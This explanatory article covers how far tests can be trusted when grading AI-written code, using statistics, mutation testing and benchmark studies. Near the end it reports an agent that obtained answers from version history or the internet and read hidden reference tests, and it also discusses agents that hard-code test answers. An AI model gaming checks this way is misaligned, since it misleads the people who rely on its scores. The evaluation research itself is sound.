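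### A procedure for using agent-written tests

Agent-written tests are good enough to use in grading if people check them first. These steps address the weaknesses above:

1. Use a separate author. A different model from the one that writes the code is best, working without the coding agent's notes or explanations.
2. Don't show the author the solution it will judge. It should get the task description and, for a repository task, the code from before the fix. This may cost little. In SWT-Bench, showing GPT-4 the gold patch and the files it changed raised its success rate only from 8.1% to 10.5%, and showing it an incorrect patch and that patch's files raised it by the same amount.
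3. Have the author list the requirements and write tests for each one, including combinations such as two files or two options at once. Each test should check the actual result, not just that some output exists.
4. Run the tests on a reference solution if there is one. If a test fails, a person should compare both the test and the solution with the task description. The agent shouldn't simply copy the solution's output into the test.
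5. Measure the mutation score before using the suite. Make mutants for every requirement and set half of them aside. Show the author the survivors from the other half and ask for more tests, then calculate the score on the half it never saw.
6. Have a person review the survivors. Each one points to a missing test, an equivalent mutant or a question that the task leaves open. A model can suggest which it is, but a person should check any claim that a mutant is equivalent, given the errors that Straubinger and colleagues found.
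7. Run the suite on several different correct solutions, since Sol's tests in SWEPatchTest rejected half of the correct patches.

Without a reference solution, the mutants have to come from a submitted program that passes the tests. The mutation score then measures how thoroughly the tests check that program's behaviour, but not whether the behaviour is correct. The reviewer also has to check the expected results against the task description, starting with any test on which programs by different models give different results.

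## How much confidence a pass gives when code is selected for passing

Even a carefully checked test suite will accept some wrong solutions, so confidence in a pass depends on the tests, how often the agent writes correct code, and how many solutions it tried before one passed.

### The chance that a passing solution is correct

Let p be the share of an agent's solutions that are correct. Let a be the share of correct solutions that the suite accepts, and b the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Of all the agent's solutions, a share pa is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and passes. This gives:

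chance that a passing solution is correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table uses a = 0.95 and b = 0.2 for two agents that each submit 1,000 solutions.

| Share of solutions that are correct | Correct and passing | Wrong and passing | Chance that a passing solution is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 570 | 80 | 88% |
| p = 0.1 | 95 | 180 | 35% |

Both rows use the same tests, but most of the weaker agent's passing solutions are wrong. For that agent's passing solutions to have a 95% chance of being correct, the suite could accept only about one in 180 wrong solutions. False rejections matter less. If the suite rejected half of all correct solutions, the chance that a passing solution from the stronger agent is correct would fall only from 88% to 79%.

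Most of the benchmark audits measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong. That share is 100% minus the last column, not b.

### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. An agent's solutions are correct 90% of the time on the easy tasks and 1% of the time on the hard ones. The test suite accepts every correct solution (a = 1) and 10% of the wrong ones (b = 0.1). The agent submits the first solution that passes.

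| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a passing solution | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,019 | 910 | 109 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,685 | 1,052 | 633 | 62% |
| No limit | 2,000 | 1,081 | 919 | 54% |

Retrying without limit raises the measured score from 51% to 100%, but adds only 171 correct solutions, along with 810 wrong ones.

The chance that a passing solution is correct is 99% on each easy task and 9% on each hard one, no matter how many attempts came before it. The overall share of passing solutions that are correct falls with more attempts because the easy tasks get a passing solution almost immediately, so nearly all later passes come from hard tasks.

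A general formula appears in work by Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* For one task, let s = pa + (1 − p)b be the chance that an attempt passes. If the agent makes N attempts and submits one of those that pass, chosen at random, its chance of submitting a correct solution is:

(pa / s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>)

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate approaches but never exceeds pa/s. Iyengar also proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N × b. With b = 0.001, they lower it by at most one percentage point over ten attempts, so a few retries do little harm if the tests are very good.

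Automated program repair had this problem too. Wu and colleagues describe Long and Rinard's analysis of two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Giving the systems more kinds of edits could make them find fewer correct repairs, because they came across a wrong patch that passed first.

### Experiments on resampling

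Imperfect tests also limit how far a weak model can catch up with a strong one by retrying. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted solutions that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then used the larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites to decide which of those were correct. They had at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

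The weaker a model was, the smaller the share of its passing solutions that were correct. For several models, that share was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt. Such a model can't match GPT-4o's accuracy by retrying, no matter how many attempts it makes. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, but these were common. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing solutions were correct.

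Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong solution does harm. Their simplified model works like the example above, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of solutions correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept all correct solutions and 25% of wrong ones. As a result, 84% of accepted solutions are correct if Llama makes one attempt per task, and 72% if it retries until a solution passes.

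Suppose accepting a wrong solution does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. If the first attempt fails, the task is probably hard, but a second attempt still has a 26% chance of producing an accepted correct solution and a 19% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. If that fails too, the chances for a third attempt are 15% and 21%, so it's better to stop. In the experiments on HumanEval, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. In the simplified model, when the harm was ten times the benefit, almost none of the models was worth using even once.

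These numbers apply to short functions and models from 2024, but the limit on retrying holds wherever tests accept some wrong solutions.

Iyengar's later analysis adds that b depends on the model as well as the test suite. Across 17 models, the share of wrong solutions that the original HumanEval tests accepted ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' passes are less reliable, because weaker models also write far more wrong solutions. With a = 1, 88% of passes are correct for a model that is right 10% of the time and has a b of 1.5%, compared with 95% for a model that is right 85% of the time and has a b of 31%. But a value of b measured on an older model may be much too low for a newer, stronger one.

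A stricter filter can make results worse. Iyengar examined patches for SWE-bench Verified that a language model had scored for correctness. With one patch per task, submitting only those that scored above 0.5 lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. A strict filter became useful at about four attempts per task.

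### What 764 random tests can establish

The formula above needs p, a and b, which are often unknown. Without them, we can still get a weaker statistical guarantee if the tests are a random sample of real use.

If a program's failure rate, the share of real uses on which it gives a wrong result, is θ, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − θ)<sup>n</sup>. HumanEval+ has an average of 764 tests per task, and setting (1 − θ)<sup>764</sup> to 5% gives θ ≈ 0.39%. A program with a higher failure rate would pass all 764 tests less than 5% of the time, so a pass supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use the same calculation to decide how many samples they need to rule out a given rate of disagreement between generated programs.

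Suppose an agent wrote 1,000 candidates before anyone drew the tests, and somebody picked one that passed. The chance that at least one bad candidate passed by luck is at most 1,000 × (1 − θ)<sup>764</sup>, and setting this to 5% gives θ ≈ 1.3%. Restoring the 0.4% bound would take about 2,500 tests. With 764 tests, a million candidates would raise the bound only to 2.2%, so the bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, as long as the list is fixed in advance.

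The share of passing programs that meet a 95% confidence bound can be far below 95%, or even zero. Suppose every program an agent writes fails on 1% of uses. About one in 2,200 will pass all 764 tests, and that program also fails on 1% of uses. A report that gave only the 764 passes and the 0.4% bound would be wrong every time.

Real test suites don't meet the conditions for these bounds:

- Nobody drew the tests at random from real use. Most of HumanEval+'s inputs are altered copies of earlier ones, so many are alike. If 764 tests were near-copies of ten random inputs, they would be worth little more than ten tests, which only support a bound of 26%.
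- Some inputs can't reveal a fault. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give the example of a function that returns 0 for every negative number. Random negative inputs hardly test it. They found that inadequate random testing had inflated correctness scores by 31 percentage points on KernelBench, a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors.
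- The expected results may be wrong.
- Users may not choose inputs at random. An attacker who knows the one input that breaks a program can use it every time.

Tests aimed at likely mistakes may catch more wrong programs than the same number of random tests, but they don't support a numerical bound on the failure rate.

### When test results guide the next attempt

The bound for 1,000 candidates still holds if an agent writes them one at a time, as long as it learns only that each one failed and stops at the first pass. Its second candidate is whatever it writes after one failure, its third is whatever it writes after two, and so on, so the tests affect only how many candidates it writes, not what each one contains.

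The guarantee weakens if the grader also reports how many of the 764 tests passed. Each failed attempt has 764 possible results, and the agent can respond to each with a different program. After ten failures, its next candidate could be any of 764<sup>10</sup> programs, and the same calculation gives a bound of about 9%. An agent that can read the tests can store all 764 answers in its program, so its pass guarantees nothing about other inputs.

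*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes the problem as using the same check to guide the search and judge its result, which favours programs fitted to the check. Wu and colleagues count a test as exposed even if the agent sees only its verdict, not its code. By the calculation above, a bare "failed" reveals much less than a detailed report, but a reader still needs to know how many such verdicts the agent received.

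In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a model revises its patches using test results. For each of the 449 tasks in TDD-Bench Verified, the repair system Agentless produced an initial patch and the generator e-Otter++ produced a test, both using the same language model. If the patch failed the generated test, the model could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. The researchers then ran hidden tests on every patch that passed the generated test.

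| | Passed the generated test | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, initial patches | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, initial patches | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The overall rates rose only a little because most patches had passed on the first attempt. Of the 22 patches by Claude that passed only after refinement, 14 failed the hidden tests. The other eight passed them, but one of those tasks had already been solved and refinement broke the solutions to two other tasks, so the net gain was five tasks.

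In one task, Django displayed JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON's. The refined patch converted the data to JSON and passed the generated test. If the conversion failed, the patch showed the placeholder for an empty value, but the hidden test requires the data as ordinary Python text. The issue doesn't cover data that can't be converted, so the patch's failure on the hidden test may partly reflect an unstated requirement. Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate faults in the patches from faults in the tests.

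The experiment also can't show that feedback caused the higher failure rate. Refinement ran only on tasks where the initial patch had failed, and these were probably harder, so simply retrying might have produced a similar result. When the researchers told Claude only that the test hadn't passed, and withheld the test itself and the other debugging information, 8 of the 14 newly passing patches still failed the hidden tests. That is 57%, compared with 64% when Claude had that information, which is too small a difference to mean much with so few patches.

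Showing agents better tests doesn't reliably solve the problem. In an experiment reported in *SpecBench* (2026), agents could see increasingly thorough tests, up to ones about as complex as the hidden suite, but the gap between visible and hidden results neither shrank nor grew consistently. Richer tests helped agents that could do the task but lacked information, and could backfire when the combinations of features were too hard for them.

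### Training on weak tests

Many coding models are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that if the reward is a pass, a false acceptance reinforces wrong behaviour and a false rejection penalises correct behaviour. Two studies from late 2026 measured how much these errors matter and got different results.

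In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 17,861 repository tasks with confirmed fail-to-pass tests. On 5,351 of them, an AI agent could write a plausible but wrong patch that passed. The researchers strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

The run with stronger tests scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every checkpoint compared. It reached 59.1% after 200 training updates, while the run with weaker tests never got above 55.5% in 350. Choosing by training scores alone would have meant picking the worse model. After 250 updates, all eight of the model's attempts passed on 40.9% of tasks in the run with weaker tests, but on only 29.0% in the run with stronger tests.

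*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from stronger tests. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 tasks, with three runs for each version of the data. Before training, they sampled patches for these tasks and found that at least 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong. They counted only patches that two AI models had judged incorrect and that broke existing behaviour in a test run. They added 493 tests to 143 of the tasks, but the model's scores on two other benchmarks changed by only −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

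In a sample from training, the added tests caught only a quarter of the wrong passing patches, which may be why they had so little effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues used only tasks whose tests they had found too weak, and strengthened all of those tests. But they did only one run of each kind, so their result needs repeating. Neither study can show whether the trained models write fewer wrong patches that pass, because the benchmarks used to compare the models accept some wrong patches.

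Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that training does not steadily teach a model to exploit gaps in the tests. They applied the new tests to passing patches from the runs that had trained without them. On the 143 tasks, the new tests rejected about 19% of these patches throughout training, with no upward trend. The runs lasted only 80 updates, so longer training could still have this effect.

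False rejections were more clearly harmful. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests Zhang and colleagues could judge, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes. Removing or repairing these tasks, while keeping the number and difficulty of tasks the same, raised scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points.

### Very low failure rates

A failure rate of 0.4% is acceptable for some purposes but not others. A function that runs a million times a day could pass 764 random tests and still fail almost 4,000 times a day.

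Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined systems such as flight controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the same calculation as before, showing that a system meets this limit with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of realistic testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 34 years on 10,000. If developers change the software after a failure, they have to start the testing again.

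They also considered having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently, but confirming that they do would take as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system. Using several AI agents has the same drawback. Iyengar notes that all 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 issues, so agents' failures overlap.

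For fuzzing, Marcel Böhme, a co-author of Valentin's paper, has developed ways to estimate residual risk, the chance that the next input will expose a bug when none has so far. A simple version counts the parts of the program that exactly one input has reached. If there are 50 such parts after a million random inputs, the chance that the next input reaches something new is about 50 in a million, or 0.005%. This is an upper limit on the residual risk if every bug would show up as newly reached code.

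ChatGPT's unsorted answer to HumanEval task 58 breaks that condition, because the input that exposes the bug reaches no new code. Many fuzzers also generate more inputs like those that reached new code, so the chance of finding a bug changes during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that simple estimators then greatly underestimate the risk, and proposed corrections. Even a corrected estimate applies only to the inputs the fuzzer generates, which may differ greatly from those in real use.

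### Properties, fuzzing and proofs

A property-based test states a rule that every result must obey and checks it on many generated inputs, so nobody has to write out each expected result. Task 58 needs two rules:

```python
def check(l1, l2):
    out = common(l1, l2)
    assert all(x < y for x, y in zip(out, out[1:]))  # sorted, no repeats
    assert set(out) == set(l1) & set(l2)             # the shared elements
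```

Random lists would soon show that ChatGPT's answer is wrong, as long as they include numbers above 7. The rules also have to be complete, because without the last line, a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

Fuzzing can detect crashes without any rules, but detecting other mistakes requires something to compare the output with. Valentin and colleagues compare several programs that a model has written for the same task. If the task has only one right answer and two programs give different results for the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. If two randomly chosen programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the average failure rate must be at least 5%. In experiments with 16 models, disagreement revealed about two thirds of the cases in which a model had written wrong programs for a task, with no false alarms, but this method can't reveal a mistake that all the programs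 share.

A machine-checked proof covers every possible input. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as having no false acceptances, since a proof that passes is valid. But a proof establishes only what the specification states. If the specification for `common` requires only a sorted list without repeats, a function that always returns an empty list can be proved correct. *SpecRL* (2026) addresses this weakness for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, by training a model to write specifications. It scores each specification by how many impossible results it rejects, much as a mutation score rates a test suite.

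### What a grader should report

Readers need more than the number of passes to judge how much confidence those passes give. Wu and colleagues propose a detailed record for program repair. The table gives a shorter one for grading AI-written code, with invented entries.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Tests and results that the agent saw | The project's existing tests, but no hidden tests or their results |
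| Number of attempts and how one was chosen | One attempt per task |
| Mutation score and surviving mutants | 46 of 50 killed (92%), with the code of the four survivors |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 of 120 (7.5%) |
| Correct solutions rejected | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Solutions that reviewers couldn't classify | 11 |

The grader should check the first entry against the agent's logs, because agents sometimes gain access to hidden tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined 60 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by an agent in a default set-up. In 19 of them, the agent had obtained the answer improperly, for example from the project's version history or the internet, and in 13 it had read the reference tests. The agent solved 65% of the tasks in that set-up and 50% when the researchers blocked these routes.

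The two error rates should come from a random sample of the agent's own solutions, including ones that failed, each judged on better evidence than the suite itself. The mutation score can't replace these rates because mutants differ from agents' mistakes, but the surviving mutants show some of the wrong programs the suite accepts.

With both error rates, a reader can work out how far to trust a pass without knowing p. If agents make one attempt per task and a share s of the solutions passes, then:

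p = (s − b) / (a − b)

In the example, a = 0.95 and b = 0.075. If 60% of the solutions pass, p is 60%, and 95% of the passing solutions are correct. If only 20% pass, p is about 14%, and 68% of the passing solutions are correct. The 68% figure is very uncertain, because a sample of 120 wrong solutions leaves b anywhere from about 4% to 14%. As b rises across that range, the share of passing solutions that are correct falls from 84% to 35%, so a grader of weak agents needs a much larger sample of wrong solutions.
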